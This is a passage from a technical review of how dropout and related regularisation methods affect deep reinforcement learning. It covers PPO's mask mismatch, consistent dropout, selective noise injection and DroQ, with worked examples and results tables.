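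In the other, they increased the entropy bonus, a reward that PPO gives the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

and the algorithm adds $k_H H(\pi)$ to its objective. With seven actions, a policy that chooses among them evenly has an entropy of 1.95. One that gives 0.95 to a single action and divides the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.29. The unregularised agent already used $k_H = 0.01$, which makes these two bonuses 0.019 and 0.003.

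The two methods improved generalisation by similar amounts. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, a summary of the work, likewise ranks added randomness above the other methods. But Cobbe and colleagues point out that a game that is already unpredictable would probably benefit less from it.

This result also raises a question about why dropout helped. An agent that draws a new dropout mask at each step mixes the policies of many smaller networks. If $p(m)$ is the probability of mask $m$, the entropy of the mixture is at least as large as the average entropy of its parts:

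$$H\left(\sum_m p(m)\, \pi(\cdot \mid s, m)\right) \geq \sum_m p(m)\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, m)\big).$$

Suppose half the masks give two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half give them 0.5 each. The average entropy across masks is 0.51, but the agent picks the first action with probability 0.7 overall, so the entropy of its overall behaviour is 0.61. Dropout could therefore have helped partly by making the agent's behaviour more varied, rather than by preventing units from relying on each other. An experiment could separate the two explanations by lowering the entropy bonus for agents with dropout until they acted as randomly as agents without it.

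### Combining the methods

Cobbe and colleagues combined data augmentation, batch normalisation and L2, and found that the combination did only slightly better on unseen levels than the best of the three alone. They suggest that the methods may address similar causes of overfitting, which would explain the small gain. They had little success combining random actions or a high entropy bonus with the other methods, and did not know why.

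That combination didn't include dropout, but *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) later tested dropout using the CoinRun code with the same network and default settings. It added dropout to L2 and data augmentation in several ways, all of which ended at roughly the same test score, significantly below the baseline agent's. The paper concludes that dropout is not suitable for combining with these two methods.

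The follow-up also found a different best dropout rate, 0.2 instead of 0.1, whereas the best L2 strength was again $10^{-4}$. The rates may differ because Cobbe and colleagues also applied dropout to earlier layers, while the follow-up got better results without dropout there. Two successive layers with a rate of 0.1 let a signal through with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, close to the 0.8 of a single layer with a rate of 0.2. The two setups may therefore add similar amounts of noise, although IMPALA-CNN's residual connections make this only a rough comparison. Either way, a dropout rate that works in one network isn't a safe default for another.

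### The undocumented dropout in the CoinRun code

Hausknecht and Wagener later inspected the CoinRun code and found that it contained a variant of consistent dropout, which reuses the mask from when the agent acted. Cobbe and colleagues had not mentioned this in their paper. Hausknecht and Wagener report it in a footnote and don't describe how the variant differs from their own method.

The CoinRun result is therefore evidence for dropout with a reused mask, not for plain dropout. A reader of the original paper would reasonably assume that the agents used plain dropout. But adding an ordinary dropout layer to PPO would test a different method, and a failure would not contradict the CoinRun result. The best rate of 0.1 may not carry over to plain dropout either, since drawing a new mask for each pass adds noise to PPO's probability ratio that reusing the mask avoids.

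### What the two studies establish about dropout

The CoinRun study provides clearer evidence that dropout can help by itself, because it tests dropout separately from the other methods and finds a smaller generalisation gap on unseen levels. But the evidence comes from one game and one set of 500 levels, and the paper doesn't describe the form of dropout used. In the same study, L2 helped more than dropout with half the training, and making the agent act more randomly helped even more.

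The Atari scores are weaker evidence about dropout than they seem, because the agents also used L2. They show that a mild combination of dropout and L2 can help DQN in one unfamiliar mode and hurt it in another, and that the benefit can be much larger after fine-tuning than in a zero-shot test. Neither study gives a good reason to choose dropout over L2, and the follow-up in CoinRun suggests that someone who already uses L2 and data augmentation should leave out dropout.

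## Why dropout disrupts policy-gradient training, and three repairs

Dropout often destabilises policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and A2C, and developers of reinforcement learning software have mostly left it out. Hausknecht and Wagener surveyed six popular open-source frameworks and found that none supported it.

### Is there already too much variance?

In 2018 MattHamilton, a user of the question-and-answer site AI Stack Exchange, asked why examples of reinforcement learning never seem to use dropout. Dennis Soemers replied that dropout adds variance to a learning process that already has plenty. The agent chooses actions partly at random, and the environment may be random too, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. DQN's targets also shift as the network trains. DQN uses a target network to reduce this shifting, and extra noise works against that effort.

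A commenter on the same page had tried dropout on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The agent normally solved the task in 400 episodes, but with dropout it never did, whatever other settings the commenter changed. Other kinds of regularisation did no harm and sometimes helped.

The objection that dropout adds variance is reasonable, but two results point to a more specific fault. Random actions also add variance, yet they improved play on unseen CoinRun levels more than L2 or dropout did. Dropout also does much less damage when the algorithm reuses old masks, even though the agent still acts with dropout noise.

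### Acting under one mask and learning under another

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ so that the expected return $J$ rises:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The algorithm estimates this average from actions the agent took, so $\pi_\theta$ has to be the policy that chose them, unless the algorithm corrects for the difference. With plain dropout, the agent draws a mask $m$ and picks an action from $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$. When the algorithm later learns from that action, the network draws a new mask $m'$ and returns $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m')$, which is a different policy even though the weights are the same.

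Suppose a PPO agent in a platform game jumps, and the network gave jumping a probability of 0.50 under the dropout mask used at that step. Before changing any weights, PPO runs the network again on the same observation with a new mask, and the probability of jumping comes out as 0.65. The ratio is then $0.65/0.50 = 1.30$, when it should be exactly 1. This exceeds the clip limit of 1.2 set by the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the jump was a good move, it contributes no gradient to the update, as if training had already raised its probability too far.

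| Probability under the new mask | Ratio | Update if the jump was good | Update if the jump was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.30 | none | lowers the probability |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | raises the probability | lowers the probability |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | raises the probability | none |

Dropout's random masks therefore partly determine which experiences PPO excludes from its updates. Even when PPO learns from an action, it adjusts a different subnetwork from the one that produced the action.

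A2C has no clipping to limit the damage, and the problem is worse when actions are continuous. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run, the network outputs a mean for each joint, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around that mean. Suppose the agent acts exactly at the mean, and a new mask then shifts the mean by 0.3. The gradient of the log probability with respect to the mean has a magnitude equal to the shift divided by the variance, which is 0.3 if the standard deviation is 1 and 30 if it is 0.1. The same shift therefore has a much larger effect as the agent becomes more certain of its actions. Hausknecht and Wagener report that the mismatch gets worse during training, and this may be one reason why.

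They also measured how much an untrained network's output can differ between two dropout masks. In a simple three-layer network with four possible actions, two masks at a dropout rate of 0.1 produced different most likely actions 18% of the time. An untrained network rates all four actions almost equally, so a tiny disturbance can change which comes first, and the 18% figure makes the difference look larger than it is. A small GPT, the type of network used in language models, was far more sensitive. With continuous actions, a rate of 0.1 changed its output by 0.26 on average, slightly more than a rate of 0.75 changed the simple network's output.

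Dropout stops some algorithms from learning at all. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, rejects any update that moves the policy too far. According to *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, switching dropout masks already changes the policy by more than TRPO's limit, so TRPO never makes an update. Many versions of PPO similarly end a round of updates early if the policy has moved too far, and Hausknecht and Wagener found that plain dropout often triggered this immediately. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes a related fault in language-model training, in which the program that generates text and the program that learns from it compute different probabilities from identical weights.

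### Plain dropout in three frameworks

To rule out a bug in one program as the cause of this failure, Hausknecht and Wagener added dropout to the policy networks of A2C and PPO in three frameworks and trained agents on HalfCheetah with each framework's recommended settings.

| Framework | A2C with dropout | PPO with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Tianshou | 5 of 16 runs ended with returns of −30 million or worse | all 16 runs crashed with numerical errors |
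| RLlib | 5 of 6 runs unstable | 2 of 6 runs unstable |
| Stable-Baselines3 | all 12 runs finished, 7 with very large losses | all 12 runs finished, scoring 21% lower on average |

Other settings affected stability. All five A2C failures in Tianshou were in runs that didn't restrict actions to a fixed range. Networks with Tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1, were more stable than those with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit.

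The 21% drop in Stable-Baselines3 combines opposite results. PPO's average score fell by 47% in networks with Tanh units but rose by 36% in networks with ReLU units, where the score without dropout was already low. Each combination of settings had only one run, so neither figure is reliable. Still, the tests show that plain dropout can break training in several independent programs, though how badly depends on the details of the setup.

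*Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* tested dropout on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs per setting. Its agents acted with dropout off and learned with it on, so the mismatch was between a full network and a masked one. A method counted as an improvement on a task if its average score minus one standard deviation was above the average without regularisation. By this measure, dropout improved none of the nine tasks with A2C, four with PPO, and five with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. Dropout also made scores clearly worse in 44% of cases, all of them with A2C or PPO. The four PPO successes are a little surprising, but dropout slightly lowered PPO's average standardised score over all nine tasks, from −0.28 to −0.35.

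### Consistent dropout: storing the mask

Hausknecht and Wagener's solution is to save the mask the agent acted under and apply it again when learning from that action. They justify this by treating the mask as part of the action. At each step, the agent now "chooses" both a mask and a move, with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a, m \mid s) = p(m)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s, m).$$

The environment responds only to the move, so the advantage still depends only on $s$ and $a$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the coin-flip probabilities $p(m)$ don't depend on the weights, so their gradient is zero:

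$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a, m \mid s) = \nabla \log p(m) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, m) = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, m).$$

The ordinary policy gradient with the stored mask is therefore correct on average. In PPO's ratio, $p(m)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. In the jumping example, PPO now divides 0.50 by 0.50, so the ratio is 1 until the weights change.

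The algorithm needs only small changes:

1. At each step, draw a mask $m$, pick an action from $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$, and observe the reward.
2. Store the mask along with the observation, action and reward.
3. During updates, run the network on each stored observation with its stored mask.

This takes about as much computation as plain dropout. It needs some extra memory to store the masks, but only one bit per unit. The HalfCheetah network has two layers of 64 units, so its masks take 128 bits, or 16 bytes, per step.

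The derivation applies to an agent that acts with dropout switched on. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, which gives a policy that the algorithm never directly optimised. But in HalfCheetah, switching dropout off for evaluation raised PPO's score on average by 2% for agents trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, 17% at 0.25 and 46% at 0.5.

*Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning* (2025) questions whether the masks must match. It agrees that plain dropout makes PPO's ratio differ from 1 at the first update, but argues that giving the network a different pattern of inputs when learning than when acting can help. Its method varies the order in which the network fills in the parts of a solution, so the argument may not carry over to dropout.

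### Averaging over masks instead

Hausknecht and Wagener also tried a repair that doesn't require storing masks. To an observer who can't see the masks, an agent with dropout follows the average of its policies under all masks. The algorithm can use the gradient of this average, which is a weighted average of the gradients under each mask. A mask gets more weight if it makes the chosen action more likely. If the two masks in the jumping example were the only ones and equally likely, the action's average probability would be 0.575, and the masks would get weights of $0.50/1.15 = 0.43$ and $0.65/1.15 = 0.57$.

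Averaging over every dropout mask is infeasible in a real network, since 128 units allow $2^{128}$ masks. Hausknecht and Wagener therefore sampled masks at random for each action. With PPO on HalfCheetah, training was highly unstable even with 100 masks per action, because the estimated gradients varied so much.

The published formula may have contributed to this, because it multiplies each mask's weight by $p(m)$. Sampling already favours likely masks, so $p(m)$ counts twice. At a dropout rate of 0.1, every additional dropped unit divides a mask's weight by nine. With 128 units, the number of dropped units varies by three or four between typical masks, so one or two masks can dominate the sample. If the code follows the formula, the experiment doesn't show that averaging over masks is unworkable, though storing the masks would still take less computation.

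### How well stored masks work

The table shows each task's score at a dropout rate of 0.1 as a fraction of its score without dropout. The first three tasks involve simulated robots and the last three are Atari games. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Task | A2C, plain | A2C, consistent | PPO, plain | PPO, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Hopper | 0 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
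| Walker2d | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| BeamRider | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Breakout | 0 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Seaquest | 1.56 | 2.08 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

A2C gains the most from consistent dropout. It learned essentially nothing on the robot tasks with plain dropout, but recovered most or all of its normal score with consistent dropout. PPO benefits clearly in HalfCheetah and Walker2d and not at all in Hopper. The Seaquest figures mean little, because every agent played the game badly with settings tuned for BeamRider.

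On the robot tasks, the gap between plain and consistent dropout widens at higher dropout rates. At a rate of 0.5 in HalfCheetah, PPO scored 0.07 with plain dropout and 0.55 with consistent dropout. But in Breakout at the same rate, plain dropout did better, scoring 0.53 to consistent dropout's 0.28. Hausknecht and Wagener noticed that agents with consistent dropout could become overconfident in Atari games and quickly settle on a few actions. They think small amounts of plain dropout can help PPO in these games because the noise keeps its behaviour more varied.

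In the PPO comparison, some of the advantage of consistent dropout may come from the safeguard that ends a round of updates early. The agents with consistent dropout used it, but Hausknecht and Wagener had to turn it off for plain dropout because the agent wouldn't have learned at all otherwise. They note that turning it off lowers Atari scores even without dropout. However, being able to use the safeguard is itself a benefit of storing masks.

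The results are clearer for GPT. PPO couldn't train a four-layer GPT to do better than random on HalfCheetah with plain dropout at any dropout rate, but training with consistent dropout was stable at every rate tested.

All these agents played in their training environments, so the experiments measured stability, not generalisation. Agents without dropout scored slightly higher on average, as one would expect when there are no unseen levels for regularisation to help with. Hausknecht and Wagener left for later work the question of whether dropout improves generalisation.

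### Selective noise injection: acting with a fixed mask

Storing masks corrects the probabilities but doesn't stop the agent from acting with part of its network missing. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues had already addressed this in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, the follow-up to the CoinRun experiments. They identified three ways in which noise can do harm:

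- It can make the agent take bad actions, which may end an episode before the agent sees what comes later.
- It makes PPO's ratio vary, because the noise differs between acting and learning.
- It disturbs the critic, the value function that estimates the advantage.

Dropout in the critic also adds noise to the advantage estimates. The single-step estimate depends on the difference between two of the critic's values. Suppose an action's true advantage is 0.1 and dropout adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each value. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.42, roughly four times the advantage. The algorithm will often discourage a good action as a result, even if the policy's probabilities are exactly right.

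Selective noise injection keeps the noise out of all three places and lets it back in for part of the policy update. Write $\bar\pi$ and $\bar V$ for the policy and the critic with their noise suspended, and $G(\text{acting policy}, \text{updated policy}, \text{critic})$ for the resulting policy gradient. The update is

$$G_{\text{SNI}} = \lambda\, G(\bar\pi_{\text{old}}, \bar\pi_\theta, \bar V) + (1-\lambda)\, G(\bar\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_\theta, \bar V).$$

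Both terms use the same experience, which the agent collected with its noise turned off. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the update comes from the noise-free term. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the good jump has a ratio of 1 in the noise-free term and 1.30 in the noisy term, PPO clips only the noisy term, so the agent still learns from the jump at half strength.

"Suspending" dropout here means fixing the mask, not switching dropout off. Igl and colleagues got better results by drawing one mask and keeping it while the agent collected a batch of experience and learned from it. Setting $\lambda = 1$ therefore doesn't remove dropout, since each batch still trains a different subnetwork. They took this approach from the CoinRun code, which shows that the original CoinRun experiment also used one mask per batch. Consistent dropout instead draws a new mask at every step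 and stores it.

In CoinRun, selective noise injection made agents with dropout learn faster, and they learned fastest with $\lambda = 1$. It also improved their test scores when they used neither L2 regularisation nor data augmentation. But even with selective noise injection, dropout wasn't worth adding to those two methods.

### An information bottleneck in place of dropout

Igl and colleagues had more success when they replaced dropout with a different source of noise. An information bottleneck is a layer that limits how much the rest of the network can find out about the observation. The layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each unit, and the network draws a random value $z$ from the corresponding bell curve. The policy sees only $z$. Training adds a penalty for every unit whose bell curve differs from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a unit with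 mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is

$$\beta \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength.

A unit that always outputs the standard normal distribution incurs no penalty but gives the policy no information. A unit that signals an approaching enemy with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ incurs a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. Training can favour this signal despite the penalty if it increases the agent's return, but it discourages transmitting the colour of the background, which does not help the agent. Dropout removes useful and useless signals at the same rate, whereas a bottleneck lets the network learn which ones to keep precise.

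The noise is also easy to suspend by passing on the mean instead of a random value. With $\lambda = 1$, the bottleneck acts much like an L2 penalty on the layer's activations. In CoinRun, $\lambda = 0.5$ worked better, so the noise itself seems to help. The bottleneck combined with selective noise injection scored significantly higher on unseen levels than L2 and data augmentation alone. Igl and colleagues also found that the acting policy and the updated policy differed much more with fresh dropout masks than with bottleneck noise, which may be why dropout did better with $\lambda = 1$.

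The bottleneck alone doesn't prevent overfitting. Without L2 regularization and data augmentation, the agent learned quickly at first, but its test score later fell.

These CoinRun results come from three runs per method, and the paper reports them only as graphs. Keshari audited Procgen code and found that the test scores are running averages taken during training, so each point mixes several versions of the policy. The comparison between methods is still fair because all of them were measured this way, but the scores don't describe any single finished agent.

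An experiment with 30 runs per method gives stronger evidence for the bottleneck. The agent had to cross one, two or three rooms, opening the doors between them, to reach a goal. Every episode had a new layout. The agent with a bottleneck and selective noise injection solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. Agents without a bottleneck, including those with dropout, solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. There was no separate test set, but an agent that rarely sees the same layout twice has to generalise to learn at all.

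### Mode-dependent rectification: finishing without dropout

Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026), in *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, started from a problem with batch normalisation. When they followed the usual practice of running the network in evaluation mode while the agent acted and in training mode while it learned, scores rose quickly and then collapsed. The policies in the two modes became more different as the agent improved, and the collapse came when the difference was large. Dropout is also mode-dependent, meaning it behaves differently in training and evaluation, so they expected the same repair to work for both.

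They describe the fault as a change to PPO's trust region, the range in which PPO lets the policy move in one round. If $r$ is the ratio without dropout and $\delta$ is the error that dropout adds, PPO clips $r + \delta$ instead of $r$. The true ratio can therefore move between $1 - \epsilon - \delta$ and $1 + \epsilon - \delta$ before clipping takes effect.

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an error of $+0.15$, PPO stops raising the probability of a good action once the true ratio reaches 1.05. This slows learning but is otherwise safe. With an error of $-0.15$, PPO keeps raising the probability until the true ratio reaches 1.35. The policy can then change much more than PPO is meant to allow, which can make training unstable.

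Mode-dependent rectification leaves the error in place for part of each round and then corrects the policy:

1. The agent collects a batch of experience with dropout switched off.
2. PPO makes some passes over the batch with dropout switched on.
3. PPO makes the remaining passes with dropout switched off, and the agent then collects new experience.

The total number of passes stays the same. PPO makes three passes in Procgen, for example, so one or two of them use dropout. There are no masks to store, and the agent always acts with its full network.

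The final passes may not undo an excessive change, because if a good action's ratio has already reached 1.35, the clipped objective is flat and provides no gradient to lower it. Mohamad and colleagues suggest that PPO's entropy bonus lowers the ratio by favouring less extreme probabilities. When they removed the bonus from agents with batch normalisation and rectification, scores fluctuated more. They plotted the minimum of the two most unstable runs for each setting, which illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is. They didn't repeat the test with dropout.

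### Results on games and tissue images

Mohamad and colleagues compared three agents: one with neither dropout nor normalisation, one with dropout, and one with dropout and rectification. The dropout rate was 10%. They used six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, nine Atari games with sticky actions, and a task based on microscope images of tissue, in which the agent sees a small patch of a large image and has to find it by moving and zooming. For this last task, the agent trained on 2,048 environments, and the researchers also tried a dropout rate of 20%.

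Dropout alone generally did worse than the agent without dropout, and its scores fluctuated more. With rectification, dropout beat that agent on all three benchmarks. In Procgen and the tissue task, which had held-out environments, it scored higher in both the training and held-out environments. The improvement over dropout alone was largest in Atari games such as Asterix and Seaquest.

This is the most direct evidence that repaired dropout can help PPO in unseen environments, but each result is an average of only three runs. Mohamad and colleagues also tried two ways of dividing the passes, mostly with dropout or mostly without, and reported whichever scored better, while the other agents had only one version each. If the two divisions were equally good, picking the better average would inflate the score by about a third of the standard deviation between runs, which could explain a small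 gain but not a large one.

Using dropout in only one pass per round, which is a third of the training in Procgen and a quarter in Atari, usually worked better than using it in all but one pass. The comparison agent never used dropout, so the gain, if it is real, comes from this small amount of dropout. The choice of comparison agent may also matter. In the same paper's main experiments on Procgen and Atari, agents with batch normalisation consistently outscored agents without normalisation, so the comparison agent wasn't the strongest available.

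The Procgen results also provide little evidence about overfitting. The gap between scores on training and unseen levels was small, so dropout had little to reduce, and scores rose on both. Mohamad and colleagues suggest that dropout helps the agent apply what it learns on one training level to another. That can't explain the Atari results, where the agent plays the same game every time. Dropout may simply have helped the agent learn the task.

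The tissue task is more informative because agents overfitted strongly there. Repaired dropout raised both scores and narrowed the gap between them, as one would hope from a method that reduces overfitting. But this is one task, and the researchers call for tests on more benchmarks where agents overfit. They also didn't compare rectification with consistent dropout or selective noise injection, so it isn't clear which repair works best.

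### Hiding the whole observation

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, tried a different kind of dropout in PPO. Conditional dropout replaces the entire observation with a learned placeholder in 10% of cases during updates, rather than dropping individual units, so the network learns both the usual policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ and a default policy $\pi(a)$, which gives the probability of each action when the agent has no observation.

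The idea comes from image generators, where combining the two predictions makes the output follow the user's prompt more closely. For an agent, the combined policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a)^{1-w}\, \pi(a \mid s)^{w}.$$

With $w = 1$, this is the ordinary policy. A larger $w$ exaggerates how the observation changes the default policy. Suppose the default policy gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each, and the observation raises left to 0.6. With $w = 2$, the probability of going left becomes $0.36/(0.36 + 0.16)$, or about 0.69.

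In CartPole and Acrobot, two simple discrete-action tasks, agents trained with conditional dropout did about as well as ordinary PPO at $w = 1$. Raising $w$ after training improved their scores considerably, especially when the agents had trained only briefly. On six simulated robot tasks, dropout gave little or no benefit and sometimes lowered the final score. Most agents did best with $w$ between 1 and 1.05, and larger values lowered scores, particularly in HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Walker2d.

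The mask mismatch may be part of the problem here too. The agent acts on what it sees, but in a tenth of cases PPO computes the probability of its action as if it had seen nothing. If the agent chose an action with 90% probability and the default policy gives that action 50%, the ratio starts at 0.56 instead of 1. Qi and colleagues suspect that dropout destabilises training, but they don't test this explanation.

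Removing dropout and training with $w = 1.1$ gave better results. This method updates both policies on every example and takes roughly twice the computation. In CartPole after 100,000 steps, ordinary PPO averaged 271 points, while agents trained this way averaged 338 when tested at $w = 1$ and 459 at $w = 20$. Exaggerating the policy after training can therefore help without dropout. Each average covers five trained agents, all tested on the task they had trained on.

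## Dropout in value learning, where the overfitting is to stored experience

PPO discards each batch of experience after a few passes, but DQN and other off-policy algorithms keep theirs in a replay buffer and can learn from the same transition thousands of times. A value network trained this way can overfit to the buffer, meaning that its estimates fit the stored transitions but are wrong for others in the same environment. Unlike an agent that has memorised its training levels, an agent with this problem may play badly even where it trained.

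Developers accept this risk because experience can be hard to collect, for instance when it has to come from a real robot. The update-to-data ratio is the number of updates per environment step. According to *R2R2* (2026), a paper on heavily reused experience, standard off-policy algorithms usually keep this ratio at 1 to avoid overfitting, but more recent ones tend to use ratios of around 20. At a ratio of 20, with 256 transitions in each update, a run of 300,000 steps uses each transition about 5,000 times on average, and the earliest ones about 21,000 times because they are in the buffer from the start.

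### Overestimation

A value network's targets contain its own estimates, so it also fits the errors in those estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The higher of the two is $+1$ three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. DQN uses the highest estimate in its target, so this error raises the estimated value of the previous state, and later updates spread it to earlier states.

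Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm for simulated robots, has the same problem. Its actions are continuous, so it can't compare them all and instead trains a policy network to choose actions to which its value networks assign high values. This favours actions whose values are overestimated. To counter this, SAC trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates. In the example above, the lower of two independent estimates is $+1$ only a quarter of the time, and the estimate for the better-looking action now averages $-0.125$. With three estimates per action, the average falls to $-0.53$.

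### Dropout in DQN

Averaging many noisy estimates also reduces error, and dropout can average many networks with little extra compute. Sabry and Khalifa therefore added dropout to DQN in *On the Reduction of Variance and Overestimation of Deep Q-Learning* (2019), testing two variants on the pole-balancing task CartPole. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random number centred on 1, and variational dropout also learns how much noise to use. The table shows averages over ten runs.

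| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 108.0 | 54.9 | 51% |
| DQN with Gaussian dropout | 117.9 | 46.8 | 40% |
| DQN with variational dropout | 51.5 | 28.1 | 55% |

Sabry and Khalifa report that variational dropout cut the spread of scores by 49%, but it cut the score itself by slightly more. The scores of an agent that always drops the pole early vary little, so the smaller spread isn't a gain in stability. The Gaussian dropout result is more encouraging, but they tested significance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks for a difference in typical scores, not in spread.

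Sabry and Khalifa measured overestimation in a 5-by-5 grid, which is small enough to calculate the true values exactly. Both kinds of dropout reduced it, but overestimation wasn't severe enough in this grid to hurt the agent. They acknowledge that they tested only simple problems and small networks.

### REDQ: ten value networks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, made a high update-to-data ratio work without dropout. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains ten value networks from different starting weights. For each update, it picks two at random and uses the lower of their estimates to compute the target for all ten.

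The number of networks over which the minimum is taken controls the bias, as in the example with two actions. Chen and colleagues proved that if that number stays fixed, and the errors are independent and average zero, adding networks to the ensemble does not change the expected bias. The extra networks make the ensemble's average less variable.

Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with SAC at the same ratio of 20. On the two hardest tasks, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid, SAC did poorly. Its bias fluctuated during training and varied a lot between states and actions. They argue that this unevenness matters as much as the average bias, since overestimating every action by 5 points doesn't change which action looks best. REDQ kept its bias small and nearly uniform. Averaging ten networks without taking a minimum gave results between those of SAC and REDQ.

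### How DroQ works

Training ten networks takes a lot of computation. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with two networks that use dropout. Their algorithm, DroQ, repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts using its policy network, which has no dropout, and stores the transition.
2. The algorithm draws 256 transitions from the buffer. For each one, the current policy picks an action $a'$ in the next state $s'$.
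3. Two target networks, each with a fresh dropout mask, estimate the value of $a'$. The lower estimate goes into the target.
4. Both value networks, again with fresh masks, adjust their predictions towards that target.
5. After 20 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the algorithm updates the policy to favour actions with a high average value across the two networks.

The target for each transition is

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2} Q(s', a'; \theta_i^-, m_i) - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right),$$

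where $\theta_i^-$ are the weights of target network $i$ and $m_i$ is its mask. The last term is SAC's entropy bonus, with strength $\alpha$. If the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the two estimates are 50 and 48, the target without the bonus is $1 + 0.99 \times 48 = 48.52$.

New dropout masks don't cause the mismatch here that they cause in PPO, because the policy has no dropout and the loss doesn't use the probability with which the agent took the stored action.

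Hiraoka and colleagues justify the design by treating the value network's weights as uncertain. Ideally, the target would take the lower estimate from each plausible pair of networks and average these over all pairs. REDQ approximates this average by drawing one of the 45 possible pairs from its ten networks. DroQ draws a pair of dropout masks instead. Each of its networks has 512 hidden units, so at the dropout rate of 0.01 a mask removes about five.

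Two masked versions of one network share almost all their weights, so they probably make similar errors. This may be why DroQ still needs two separately trained networks. When Hiraoka and colleagues instead evaluated a single network twice with different masks, returns were lower.

Each hidden layer also uses layer normalisation. For every input, this subtracts the mean of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Unlike batch normalisation, it doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

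### DroQ compared with REDQ and SAC

Hiraoka and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, always with a ratio of 20. They report returns as learning curves rather than exact scores. DroQ and REDQ learned about equally fast in Walker2d and Ant. REDQ was slightly better in Humanoid, and DroQ was better in Hopper. Both improved much sooner than SAC in every task except Hopper.

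DroQ's main advantage is its cost, shown here for Humanoid. The last row assumes a run of 300,000 steps at the measured speed.

| | SAC | DroQ | REDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value networks | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Weights in the value networks | 166,000 | 166,000 | 822,000 |
| Peak memory | 73 MB | 73 MB | 241 MB |
| Time per environment step | 0.89 s | 0.99 s | 2.40 s |
| Time for the whole run | 3.1 days | 3.4 days | 8.3 days |

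Shrinking REDQ's ensemble also saves time but lowers performance. With three networks, REDQ ran about as fast as DroQ but did worse on every task except Hopper.

### Dropout without layer normalisation

Hiraoka and colleagues also tested DroQ without dropout, without layer normalisation and without either. In Ant and Humanoid, the full version had significantly higher returns and less bias than all three. With dropout alone, the loss and its gradients swung widely during training, and adding layer normalisation reduced these swings.

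Only some kinds of normalisation had this effect. Batch normalisation made learning very unstable. Group normalisation, which here split each layer's units into two groups and normalised each separately, worked well with dropout. A version of layer normalisation that subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation failed, so the benefit seems to come from the rescaling. Rescaling may help by limiting how large the value estimates can get. Before the learned scale and shift, a normalised vector of 256 activations always has a length of $\sqrt{256} = 16$, so neither a dropout mask nor a large weight in an earlier layer can inflate it.

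Further results suggest that dropout's own contribution is limited. With five or ten value networks, layer normalisation did about as well without dropout as with it, and Hiraoka and colleagues recommend leaving dropout out of large ensembles.

"Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning" also repeats its experiments with REDQ's original code, tuning the dropout rate for each task. The chosen rates range from 0.0001 in Hopper to 0.1 in Humanoid. At a rate of 0.0001, about 95% of masks remove no units, so in Hopper this version of DroQ is nearly the same as layer normalisation alone. Someone applying DroQ to a new task may have to search a thousandfold range of rates.

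### Is overfitting the cause?

A high update-to-data ratio could fail for reasons other than overfitting. For example, a poor agent collects poor data, and the data change as the policy changes. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, tested these explanations by training SAC agents on recorded experience from another, successful agent, so that they all learned from the same data. In one version, they also shuffled the recording so that the data didn't change systematically over time. Higher ratios still generally led to worse policies, so neither explanation is enough.

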